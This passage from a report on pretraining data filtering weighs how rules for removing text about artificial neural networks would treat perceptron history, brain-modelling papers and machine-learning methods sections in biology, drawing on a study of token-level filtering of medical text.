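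A whole-document filter must keep or discard the entire book, including imagined postcards from Morocco in verse and a working Python perceptron that distinguishes two species of iris. Tice and colleagues' blocklist would discard the book for a single mention of OpenAI.

### A Nobel Prize for the history

In 2024, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, and science writers had to explain the networks' origins. The Royal Swedish Academy covers McCulloch and Pitts, Hebb, Rosenblatt and the exclusive-or problem in about a page. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) moves from today's AI to Hebb's theory of the brain within a few sentences. Any filter now has to handle this history in physics magazines as well as psychology textbooks.

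Hopfield's own work is another boundary case. In 1982 he described a network that stores memories, with connections based on Hebb's idea. Each unit is on or off, and switches on if the weighted sum of the others is positive. The network has an energy, E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where each s is 1 or 0 and the sum counts every pair of units once. With two units and a connection of 1, the energy is 0 if only one unit is on. That unit then switches the other on, and the energy falls to −1. In a larger network, stored patterns sit at low points of the energy, so a network that starts from a misspelled word can settle into the correct one. The broad rule removes text about this memory network but keeps text about magnets, even though physicists use nearly the same formula for them.

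### Is the history worth removing?

The broad rule would remove a good deal of the history of psychology. Hebb's theory would mostly survive because it concerns living cells, but the papers by McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt would lose their central arguments. A student could still read that psychologists once disagreed about whether memories are images or connections, but not how Rosenblatt tried to settle the question with a model whose learning curves he could calculate. The dispute with Minsky and Papert would disappear almost entirely because it was about what these networks can compute.

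In return, the filter would hide very little. The perceptron rule is nearly the Rescorla–Wagner formula, which the broad rule keeps. The original papers contain nothing about language models, which did not exist yet. A model is most likely to learn about itself from sentences in modern retellings, such as Dobson and Mosteirin's claim that large language models are at their core the technology Rosenblatt developed, and the narrow rule already removes most of those sentences.

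For the perceptron, applying the narrow rule to passages seems the better choice, even if the main worry is the model's self-knowledge. Old vocabulary is also less of a problem under this rule, because the documents a modern classifier is most likely to miss contain the least information about modern AI.

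## What happens to papers that model the brain as a neural network?

Scientists still build artificial networks as theories of the brain, as Rosenblatt did, and test them against data from animals or people. Some of these networks have almost nothing in common with a language model, while others are language models that a laboratory has downloaded and compared with brain scans. A filter that treats all of these papers alike will either remove a lot of harmless biology or keep a fairly complete description of a transformer.

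*The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows how neuroscience has moved closer to computing. The researchers used a small language model to turn 21 million PubMed abstracts into vectors, so that abstracts with similar text lie close together. They then found the ten nearest neighbours of neuroscience papers from each year. Since the 1970s, fewer of those neighbours have come from physiology and pharmacology, and more from psychology, psychiatry and computation, especially after the 1990s.

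González-Márquez and colleagues also searched the abstracts for a list of statistical and machine-learning methods, and 342,070 abstracts (1.7%) mention at least one. The list includes linear regression and factor analysis, and only 38,446 abstracts (0.2%) contain the words "machine learning". The team warns that some of the abstracts they marked for "neural networks" may be about biological ones. Neither figure therefore measures how many papers model the brain with an artificial network, and nobody seems to have counted those.

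### Simulated circuits and dopamine

Simulations of small circuits are the brain models least like a language model. In a simple spiking network, each simulated cell adds up its input, loses a little of the total at every step, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. If the input is too weak, the losses offset it before the total reaches the threshold, and the cell never fires. Attractor models, such as Hopfield's memory network, describe the stable patterns a circuit settles into, and neuroscientists use them to explain how a fly keeps track of the direction it is facing. A reader of either kind of paper would learn little about language models except that their connections have strengths.

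Papers about the brain can use vocabulary that suggests they are about AI. *The role of inhibition in modeling decision making with spiking neural networks* simulates how people gather information before a choice. The researchers fitted their model to 24 volunteers doing an easier version of a task and tested it on a harder version, and they describe this using the terms "training data", "loss" and "overfit". A classifier would probably give the paper a high score for AI content, although its mechanism, in which one brain area inhibits another under mental load, has no counterpart in a language model.

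Dopamine research has more to do with how developers train a model. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine cells signal errors in the prediction of reward. Their theory extends the Rescorla–Wagner model to events spread over time:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the reward the animal expects from a given moment onwards, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a light comes on unexpectedly before a drop of juice worth 1, γ is 1, and the animal corrects half of each error:

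| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long practice | 1 | 0 |
| After long practice, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

Schultz had recorded the same shift in monkeys. Their dopamine cells fired in response to the juice before learning and to the signal afterwards, and they paused when the expected juice did not come.

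A language model receives no rewards while it learns to predict text, but developers often add a later stage in which they reward good answers, and some of the algorithms for that stage use this formula. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in machine learning in the 1980s. All three rules still keep the formula when it is used to explain dopamine, but the middle rule removes it from a textbook on training robots.

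### Networks that learn language

The connectionist networks of the 1980s were much closer to language models. Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter on the English past tense describes a network with no rule for adding "-ed". Adjustable weights connected input units, which represented the sounds of a verb, to output units, which represented the sounds of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Like many children, the network got "came" right at first, then produced forms like "comed" for a while, and later returned to the correct forms. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network made these errors because its list of verbs had suddenly changed, which does not happen to children.

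In 1990, the psychologist Jeffrey Elman published a network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. It kept a copy of its previous internal state as a memory of earlier words. He trained it on 10,000 short sentences made from 29 unlabelled words, and its internal states came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects. Elman's network is a tiny language model without attention layers, and his paper explains the next-word prediction task that today's models train on and why it teaches grammar.

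Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized connectionist models of the mind in 1988. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If the mind builds thoughts from symbols by rules, this is expected, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. A connectionist network might learn one and not the other. A network could be designed to handle both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn suspected that it would then just be implementing a symbol system. Paul Smolensky and others replied that a pattern of activity can represent the structure of a sentence without containing a separate symbol for each part.

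The argument has continued with newer models. One study found that models that write out their reasoning before they answer wrote more on problems that took people longer, and presented this as evidence against the need for symbols. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this correlation does not show that the models reason the way people do.

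The narrow rule keeps the Fodor and Pylyshyn dispute, which is about the human mind, but removes most of the 2026 exchange, which is about how AI systems reason. The broad rule removes the networks from both disputes, including the claims about them that the point about John and the girl was meant to refute.

### Vision, and then language models

A convolutional network, the usual artificial network for images, moves small grids of weights called filters across a picture. A filter with weights of −1 and 1, moved along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, gives 0, 1, 0, so it responds only at the edge. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks trained to name objects could also predict how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a picture. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues,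 2021) reports that across hundreds of such networks, the ones better at recognising objects also predicted the cells better. A reader of this research learns about layers and training, but most language models do not use convolutions.

Schrimpf and colleagues applied the same method to language, using 43 existing models and three sets of recordings from people who read or listened to sentences:

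1. They gave a model the same sentences as the people and recorded the activity of its units.
2. For each spot in the brain's language areas, they fitted a weighted sum of those units to the brain's response.
3. They used the fitted weights to predict the response to other sentences and calculated the correlation with the real response.
4. They divided this by a ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that such noisy recordings would allow.

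The best model, GPT2-XL, reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two sets of recordings and 32% on the third. On the main set, 100% of the ceiling meant a fairly modest correlation of 0.32. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, and the team concluded that the brain's language system is built for prediction.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem in step 3. The sentences used for testing often came from the same passages as the sentences used for fitting, and brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later whatever a person is reading. They built a baseline that used only information about which sentences were near each other. It predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better, and accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's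 success on the main recordings. When they tested on whole passages that had been left out of the fitting, the baseline's performance fell to zero. GPT2-XL also did worse but remained clearly ahead of the baseline.

Some of the original finding therefore survives, and the argument is now about what it means. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, put 146 comparisons through stricter tests, and simpler explanations accounted for all of them. The same tests did detect similarity between repeated recordings of brains, so they could give a positive result. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that a model's middle layers predict the brain best in Chinese, English and French, but that skill at predicting the next word does not explain why. By contrast, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*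 (2026) reports that models trained to predict brain activity badly became worse at grammar and meaning, which suggests that the resemblance has some connection with ability.

Which side is right matters little for a filter, because both have to describe language models. The critics may even reveal more about them. In an earlier version of the critique, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) investigated why a GPT2-XL with random weights could predict brain activity at all, and traced the effect to sentence length and position. The function inside the model's first layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average more than zero, so the total over all the words grows with the length of the sentence. The paper also gives the model's 48 layers and roughly 1.5 billion weights, and explains that it can attend only to the current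 and earlier tokens. A model trained on this paper would learn much more about its own design than it could from any simulated circuit.

The narrow rule is hard to apply here, for the first time among brain models. Hadidi and colleagues open by asking whether large language models process language as people do, which is a question about AI. By contrast, Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, trained their own networks to predict the next word of a story over five spans of time, then looked for brain areas that responded to surprises at each span. Their conclusions are about the cortex, so the narrow rule keeps the paper.

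### Attention in the hippocampus

The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation. Its place cells each fire only when an animal is in a particular part of a room, and grid cells in a neighbouring area fire when the animal is at regularly spaced points across the floor. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) showed that an existing model of this system does almost the same calculation as an attention layer.

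An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others and uses the similarities to decide how much of each value to add in. In the hippocampal model, a memory joins a place to whatever the animal saw there. The model stores memories by Hebb's principle, adding up each pattern p multiplied by itself, M = Σ pᵀp. If it then receives a query q, one step of recall gives

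qM = Σ (q · p)p

which is every stored memory, weighted by its similarity to the query.

Suppose an animal saw a cat at place (1, 0) and a dog at place (0, 1), and now returns to (1, 0). Its current place has a similarity of 1 to the cat's place and 0 to the dog's. The hippocampal model uses these similarities directly and recalls only the cat. A transformer first converts them into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The cat's share is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 73%, and the dog's is 27%. Multiplying the similarities by 5 before the conversion raises the cat's share to 99%.

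Whittington and colleagues also built a transformer that derived its position codes from the animal's movements, and trained it to predict what the animal would see next. The codes it learned resembled grid cells. The researchers claim that the equations of the transformer and the hippocampal model are closely related, not that the brain is a transformer. They also point out that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand language, so if the brain does something similar for language, it probably does so outside the hippocampus.

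This paper explains attention more fully than the other brain-model papers discussed here, and the middle rule removes only part of the explanation. A labeller would cut the opening section, which introduces transformers as successful machine-learning algorithms. They would keep the hippocampal model because it is a theory of the brain, although its recall equation is attention without the softmax. The narrow rule keeps nearly the whole paper.

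*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the comparison in the other direction, using the hippocampus to argue that transformers are one specialised part of a larger system that engineers have yet to build. The resemblance it describes is again functional rather than anatomical, but the narrow rule removes the paper because its subject is AI.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They called the model Centaur and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

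They left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer. If the layer multiplies its input X by a grid of weights W, the new output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α is a constant and L₁ and L₂ are two narrow grids of new weights. For a W of 8,000 by 8,000, narrow grids of width 8 need 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Training changed only the narrow grids, and it counted errors only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice, ignoring the instructions around them. Developers commonly do the same when they turn a language model into an assistant, counting errors only on the assistant's replies.

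Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by people who were not in its training data. Psychologists' specialised models assigned 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a theory of anything. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether Centaur understands the instructions it receives. According to The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they deleted the task instructions in one test, leaving only the account of what each participant did, and concluded that Centaur had probably learned patterns in the answers. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a believable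 series of choices from scratch, which is harder. Binz and colleagues had tried the harder test on three tasks and found that Centaur behaved much like people.

Centaur is a theory of the mind that is itself a language model. The middle rule removes the account of its training and keeps the comparison with human behaviour. Under the narrow rule, a labeller would have to decide whether the paper is about people or about an AI system that imitates them. The critics' papers are easier to classify as AI discourse, since they are about what such a system understands.

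### Five ambiguous words

Even where a rule is clear, the vocabulary can hide the right answer. In these invented pairs, the same word has a different meaning in each column:

| Word | Brains, animals or equipment | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Network | "The network went quiet when we blocked its excitatory synapses." | "The network went quiet when we set its positive weights to zero." |
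| Attention | "Attention to the third word strengthened the response in the temporal lobe." | "Attention to the third word strengthened its effect on the next layer." |
| Transformer | "The transformer failed, and we lost an hour of recordings." | "The transformer failed on sentences longer than any in its corpus." |
| Training | "After three weeks of training, the rats turned left nine times in ten." | "After three epochs of training, the model turned left nine times in ten." |
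| Agent | "The agent blocked dopamine receptors, and learning slowed." | "The agent ignored small rewards, and learning slowed." |

A blocklist containing any of these words would treat both sentences in a pair the same way. A classifier that uses context should get most of them right, because "synapses", "temporal lobe" and "rats" show that a sentence isn't about AI. The last sentence is still ambiguous, since some psychologists also call a person who makes choices an agent.

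Published papers contain harder cases. *Sentence processing is modulated by the current linguistic environment*, a brain-imaging study, uses "the neural networks underlying predictive influences on language processing" to refer to areas of the brain. *SIGNAL*, which describes a set of recordings for comparing brains with language models, contrasts the models with human abilities that depend on "neural networks", again meaning the brain. González-Márquez and colleagues use "training" for both their language model's training data and nurses' education.

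Abbreviations are worse. One of the most frequent triggers in Tice and colleagues' blocklist was "MI" in the same document as "risk". "MI" was presumably meant to match machine intelligence, but in medicine it means myocardial infarction, or heart attack, and medical papers often discuss the risk of one.

In brain research, "alignment" usually means that a model's activity resembles a brain's. The "brain-misaligned" models in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* are bad at predicting brain scans, and the term doesn't imply harmful goals. A classifier trained on stories about misaligned AI could easily misclassify the paper as one of them.

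### When the network is the hypothesis

Working out what each word means still leaves a problem. Compare two more invented sentences:

- "We trained a network to recognise faces, because nobody had time to sort 40,000 photographs."
- "We trained a network to recognise faces, because we suspect that the temporal lobe learns to do it in the same way."

Every word before the comma means the same thing in both sentences. The middle rule removes the first sentence and keeps the second, so a filter that applies it has to detect why the researchers built the network.

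Labels taken from journal titles are no more help here than arXiv's tags or library headings, because you can't tell from a paper's subject why its authors built a network. González-Márquez and colleagues labelled papers by searching journal titles for 38 words, including "neuroscience" and "computation". If a title contained two of the words, they picked one at random, so the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* could count as either. About two-thirds of the papers got no label. The papers by Schrimpf, Hadidi, Schmitt and Binz would get none either, because they appeared in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science Advances*. The labels were good enough for drawing a map, but the team does not treat them as the truth about each paper. A filter would keep a full account of attention if its rule was to spare neuroscience, and would discard a theory of the visual cortex if its rule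 was to remove computing.

A labeller can ask what else would be wrong if the network were wrong. When software that traces cells in photographs makes mistakes, somebody has to redraw the outlines, but if the networks that Schmitt and colleagues trained are wrong, so is their account of how the cortex follows a story. The answer is usually in the introduction or the discussion, so a labeller who sees only a passage from the methods section may not be able to tell.

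### What each rule removes

The table lists the literature in rough order of closeness to a language model. It assumes that the filter works passage by passage.

| Literature | What it could tell a model about itself | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking and attractor models | Connections have strengths | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Dopamine and reward | A formula used in some later training | Keep | Keep | Keep |
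| Connectionist models of language | Learning from errors, predicting the next word | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Deep networks as visual cortex | Layers, and how training shapes them | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Language models compared with brains | Size, layers, training task | Remove in part | Remove in part | Remove |
| Transformers and the hippocampus | How attention works | Keep most | Remove in part | Remove |
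| Centaur | How developers train a finished model further | Unclear | Remove in part | Remove |

The broad rule achieves more here than it did for the perceptron, because the last three rows contain detailed descriptions of current language models. It also loses more, since a model trained on what remained would learn that researchers had scanned people listening to stories, but not the main theories the researchers were testing.

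Most of that loss is avoidable. A researcher worried about self-knowledge could also ask labellers whether each passage describes a transformer or a large language model, for any purpose, and remove only the passages that do. That would take out the explanation of attention, the description of GPT2-XL's structure and the account of how Centaur was made. It would keep the spiking circuits, the past-tense network and the models of the visual cortex, which reveal much less. It would also keep Elman's small network and the original hippocampal model, from which a reader could still learn about next-word prediction and something very close to attention, but not that chatbots use them.

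## What happens to machine-learning methods in biology papers?

Most biologists who train a neural network do so because it is faster than a person at tasks such as watching hours of mouse video, outlining thousands of cells or working out a protein's shape, and they have no theory about the network itself. They describe it in their methods sections, often in enough detail for others to train a similar one. The narrow rule keeps these descriptions because the papers are not about AI, but the middle and broad rules remove them.

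### A network in a study of mouse mothers

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, investigated why female mice mostly neglect pups until they give birth and then look after even unrelated ones. They found two groups of brain cells that release serotonin. One group promotes care in mothers, and the other suppresses it in females that have never mated. The abstract contains nothing about machine learning. Deep in the methods, though, ten sentences describe how the team trained a network to follow the mice on video:

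| Sentence | Content | Self-relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program was Lightning Pose, which tracked seven points from the nose to the base of the tail | No |
| 2 | People labelled 870 frames from 282 videos, and the team used 80% of them for training | Slightly |
| 3 | The network was a ResNet101 pretrained on ImageNet, with the Adam optimiser, a starting learning rate of 0.001 and mean squared error as the loss | Yes |
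| 4 | Training lasted up to 750 epochs, or until the network stopped improving | Yes |
| 5–6 | The average error was about 30 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, and a second check gave 7 to 13 pixels | No |
| 7–8 | The team set a probability cut-off of 0.9 and ran the network on the remaining videos | No |
| 9 | A second program combined and smoothed the predictions | No |
| 10 | The position of the nose gave the distance each mouse travelled | No |

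A ResNet is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The learning rate sets the general step size, and an epoch is one pass through the training examples.

Much of this also applies to language models. Developers usually train them with Adam or a similar optimizer, and a transformer also adds each layer's output to its input. The loss is different, because a language model's depends on the probability it gave the correct token. But Xiao and colleagues had no reason to explain any of these terms, so a reader who had never heard of Adam would learn only a name and a few settings.

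The same settings recur from paper to paper. *Sex-specific exploration accounts for differences in valence learning* and *Imaging high-frequency voltage dynamics in multiple neuron classes of behaving mammals* both describe a ResNet-50 trained on 95% of the labelled frames for 500,000 iterations with default parameters. Both use DeepLabCut, a popular program for tracking animals. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* also uses DeepLabCut and reports a batch size of 8, while *Divergent behavioral strategies in Wistar and Wistar-Kyoto rats in a naturalistic task* uses it with a learning rate of 0.00001.

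A few search patterns would probably catch most of these passages. But a model trained on one of them has already learned most of what it could learn from the others, so removing nearly all of them might achieve very little.

Biologists describe other programs more briefly. Xiao and colleagues used TrailMap, which picks out nerve fibres in three-dimensional scans. They gave its name and some cut-offs but nothing about its design. Researchers who need the shape of a protein often mention AlphaFold in the same way. A model can learn from these passages that such programs exist, but almost nothing about how they work.

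### How many papers have such a paragraph?

Bongrand (2024), *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Durable Role in Biomedical Research and Practice?*, searched PubMed for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", and found that the share of matching papers rose from 0.2% in 2013 to 3.8% in 2023. (The 1.7% that González-Márquez and colleagues found covers several decades and a different list of methods.) Gao and Wang (2023), *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, which covers publications up to 2019, found that the use of AI terms rose sharply from 2015 in many disciplines, including biology.

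A search of this kind would probably miss Xiao and colleagues' paper, and a search of titles would miss many more. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in biomedical research*, Sardanelli, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) found that the share of PubMed's AI papers whose titles indicated they were about AI was about 30% in the early 1990s, 11% in 2008 and about 31% in 2020–2021. Their search included "neural network", so it presumably returned some papers about living cells.

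Sardanelli and colleagues suspect that authors stop putting a method in the title once it becomes routine. About 60% of papers using multivariable regression, a standard statistical technique, named it in the title in 1970, but fewer than 2% did in 2021. The same may be happening with animal tracking. *Using Machine Learning to Automate the Analysis of an Olfactory Habituation‐Dishabituation Task* relies on DeepLabCut, as do the five rodent studies already mentioned, but it is the only one of the six with machine learning in its title.

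The best evidence on what abstracts leave out comes from Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*. They had a language model pick out the methods in each paper and label them as AI or not. For about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, they did this twice, once with the abstract and once with the methods section:

| *PLOS ONE* articles | AI methods found in abstract | AI methods found in full text |
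|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Published up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Published 2020–2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |

In the life sciences, abstracts identified fewer than a quarter as many papers as the full text did. The gap has narrowed from about fivefold in older papers to less than threefold in newer ones, so AI methods have not yet disappeared from abstracts the way regression did from titles. Castro-Torres and colleagues warn that *PLOS ONE* publishes an unusual amount of quantitative research, and they did not check how often the full-text labels were wrong. The true share across all of science is probably between the two columns.

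In their count of abstracts from all journals, 4.4% of the 2024 life-science papers that reported any method reported an AI method. Neuroscience had the highest share of any life science, at 10%. The 10% may include papers that use a neural network to model the brain, because the labelling model was asked only whether a method was AI, not what it was for.

*BioMedJImpact* (2026), a dataset about biomedical journals, also relies on abstracts, using a language model to judge whether each paper is relevant to AI. Nothing in the abstract of the study of mouse mothers would lead the model to flag it. A filter trained on such labels would learn that a paper can be unrelated to AI even if it has a page about training networks.

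Counting is also difficult because people disagree about which methods are AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues gave each of 911 abstracts to three people, who agreed 75% of the time on whether the methods were AI. One hard case was the elastic net, a form of regression that keeps the weights small.

Much of what biomedical researchers call machine learning is regression. Alecu (2026), in *Machine Learning Across Heterogeneous Biomedical Data*, sorted papers that apply machine learning to well-known medical datasets. For patient records, surveys and similar tables, the main method was some form of linear model in 54% of papers and deep learning in 12%. For CAMELYON, a collection of microscope images, the main method was deep learning in 85% of papers. A filter using the middle rule would therefore remove a lot of text about regression and decision trees.

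### Deleting the paper, the section or the words

A whole-document filter could keep or discard Xiao and colleagues' paper, depending on which part it reads. The classifier that Marosi and Antal used reads the first 512 tokens, which are about serotonin and pups, so it would keep the whole paper. A filter that scored documents in chunks, as *Deep Ignorance* did, would discard several hundred sentences about maternal behaviour because of a single paragraph. Doing the same to every paper with AI methods in its full text would remove about one in eight *PLOS ONE* articles from 2020 to 2024.

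Deleting a section is more precise, and it is fairly easy to do with scientific papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues located the methods section in 95.5% of *PLOS ONE* articles by searching the headings for words such as "methods" and "procedure". For the rest, they used a small language model to find the section closest in meaning to a description of methods. Copies of papers on the web are often less tidy, and some are missing their headings.

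Deleting the whole methods section would remove far too much, since it also contains the drug doses, surgery and statistics. A filter could instead remove only the subsections under certain subheadings. In the rodent studies, these include "Animal pose estimation", "DeepLabCut" and "Video tracking and pose estimation", so a short list would find many of them. It would miss TrailMap, which Xiao and colleagues mention under light-sheet imaging.

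The options would have these effects on their paper:

| What the filter deletes | What is lost | What a model could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Everything | Nothing |
| The methods section | Doses, surgery, scoring, statistics, tracking | That serotonin affects care, but not how anyone found out |
| The tracking subsection | How the team measured movement, and how accurately | Everything else, including results that depend on the tracking |
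| The self-relevant words | The type of network and its training settings | That software tracked the mice, and how large its errors were |

The subsection matters to the paper's biological findings. When Xiao and colleagues stopped one group of cells from making serotonin, mouse mothers spent less time with their pups. This could have been because they moved less, but measurements from the network showed that they moved about as much as the other mice.

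The network's average error was more than a tenth of the image's width, so the sceptic would also want to know how the team smoothed the predictions. Deleting the subsection hides both the weakness and the attempt to fix it. The main result does not depend on the network, because people scored the sniffing, grooming and nesting by hand without knowing which treatment each mouse had received.

Deleting only the self-relevant words would avoid most of this damage. Sentence 3 would lose "ResNet101", "Adam" and the learning rate, while the sentences about accuracy and smoothing would stay. Nobody seems to have tested such a filter on machine-learning methods, but Rathi and Radford tested one on medicine.

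### Labelling medical text one token at a time

Rathi and Radford wanted to limit a model's knowledge of medicine without limiting its knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous. Medicine and biology overlap about as much as machine learning and brain science do, so this is the closest comparison with measured results.

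They based their definition of medicine mostly on the exams they planned to use as tests. It includes diagnosis and treatment, human physiology, immunology and neurology. It excludes psychology, psychiatry, animal behaviour and any biochemistry or genetics without a medical use. The definition therefore covers only part of brain science, including research on stroke patients but not studies of rats in mazes.

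Labelling every token by hand would have taken far too long, so they did it in stages:

1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. This one had about 16,000 features and came from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.
2. One version of Claude wrote a description of each feature, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600.
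3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average.
4. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This let them catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

Running the 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" help show whether it refers to a disease or malicious software.

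The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. ModernBERT-large, a bigger ready-made model, scored 0.812. A classifier for whole documents reached 0.941, which suggests that documents are easier to judge than words.

Filtering whole documents can remove a lot of useful text even when the classifier is good. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the documents were of average length, deleting them would remove non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. Medical tokens also appeared in all but about 23% of documents.

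### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. Normally, training lowers the total loss over a text, which is the sum of the losses on each token. With filtering, the total becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model therefore gets no practice at predicting medical tokens.

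Masking makes only this change. The model still reads the medical tokens when it predicts later ones, so the text makes sense, but the model may learn something about them from context. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the token, but the surrounding text becomes harder to follow.

Masking would leave the word "Adam" from Xiao and colleagues' third sentence in the model's input, so the model might still learn what kind of word tends to follow it, whereas removal would leave a gap. Masking seems a poor way to keep a model from learning how it works, because every description stays in the input.

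### What the filter achieved

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, measured how well they predicted medical text, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The largest models trained with token removal used more than 7,000 times that amount, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew.

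The figure of 7,000 is partly a product of the test, because a model that was never trained to predict medical tokens will be bad at predicting them, whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem with masking, so they also gave the largest models exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on one of these sets and on another medical test, but the difference was far smaller than the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

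They also asked the models ordinary health questions. A model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as the main causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning.

Token filtering slightly lowered exam scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. In a comparison of the two kinds of filter at many thresholds, token filtering always did less harm to biology for the same loss of medical ability. The biology text came from bioRxiv, a repository of biology papers, and the paper does not report results for neuroscience separately.

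Filtering also held up fairly well against attempts to undo it. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models further on medical papers and compared them with models whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training. At the largest size, the models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the erased models to catch up with the unfiltered ones. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

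A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. After some training in refusing medical questions, the models trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did, and they still answered ordinary questions. The models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers could perhaps teach a model without machine-learning knowledge to say that it doesn't know how it works, instead of making something up.

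### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Any filter for machine-learning methods would start with worse labels than Rathi and Radford had, so their experiments with bad labels are especially useful. Their best classifier already disagreed with the feature-based labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors did less harm.

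Lowering the threshold can compensate, because a stricter filter removes nearly all the medical text. It also removes some of everything else, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, as the models grew, stricter filters came closer to producing the ideal model, one that is bad at medicine and good at biology. But they also made the models somewhat worse at everything, which a developer with limited text might not accept.

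The labels can also be fairly crude. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained with finer labels. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on a weak one's imperfect labels outperformed the weak one, whereas a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than its weak counterpart. For machine-learning methods, this means that someone could quickly label whole paragraphs, and the classifier could learn which words matter.

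### Where medicine is a poor guide

Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about AI alignment and about how developers test models. Whole documents are written about these subjects, as they are about medicine. But machine learning in biology is mostly a tool, and it appears in individual paragraphs of papers about mice, proteins and tumours. This strengthens the case for filtering tokens instead of deleting documents, but it also means the classifier has to find a few relevant words among thousands of irrelevant ones.

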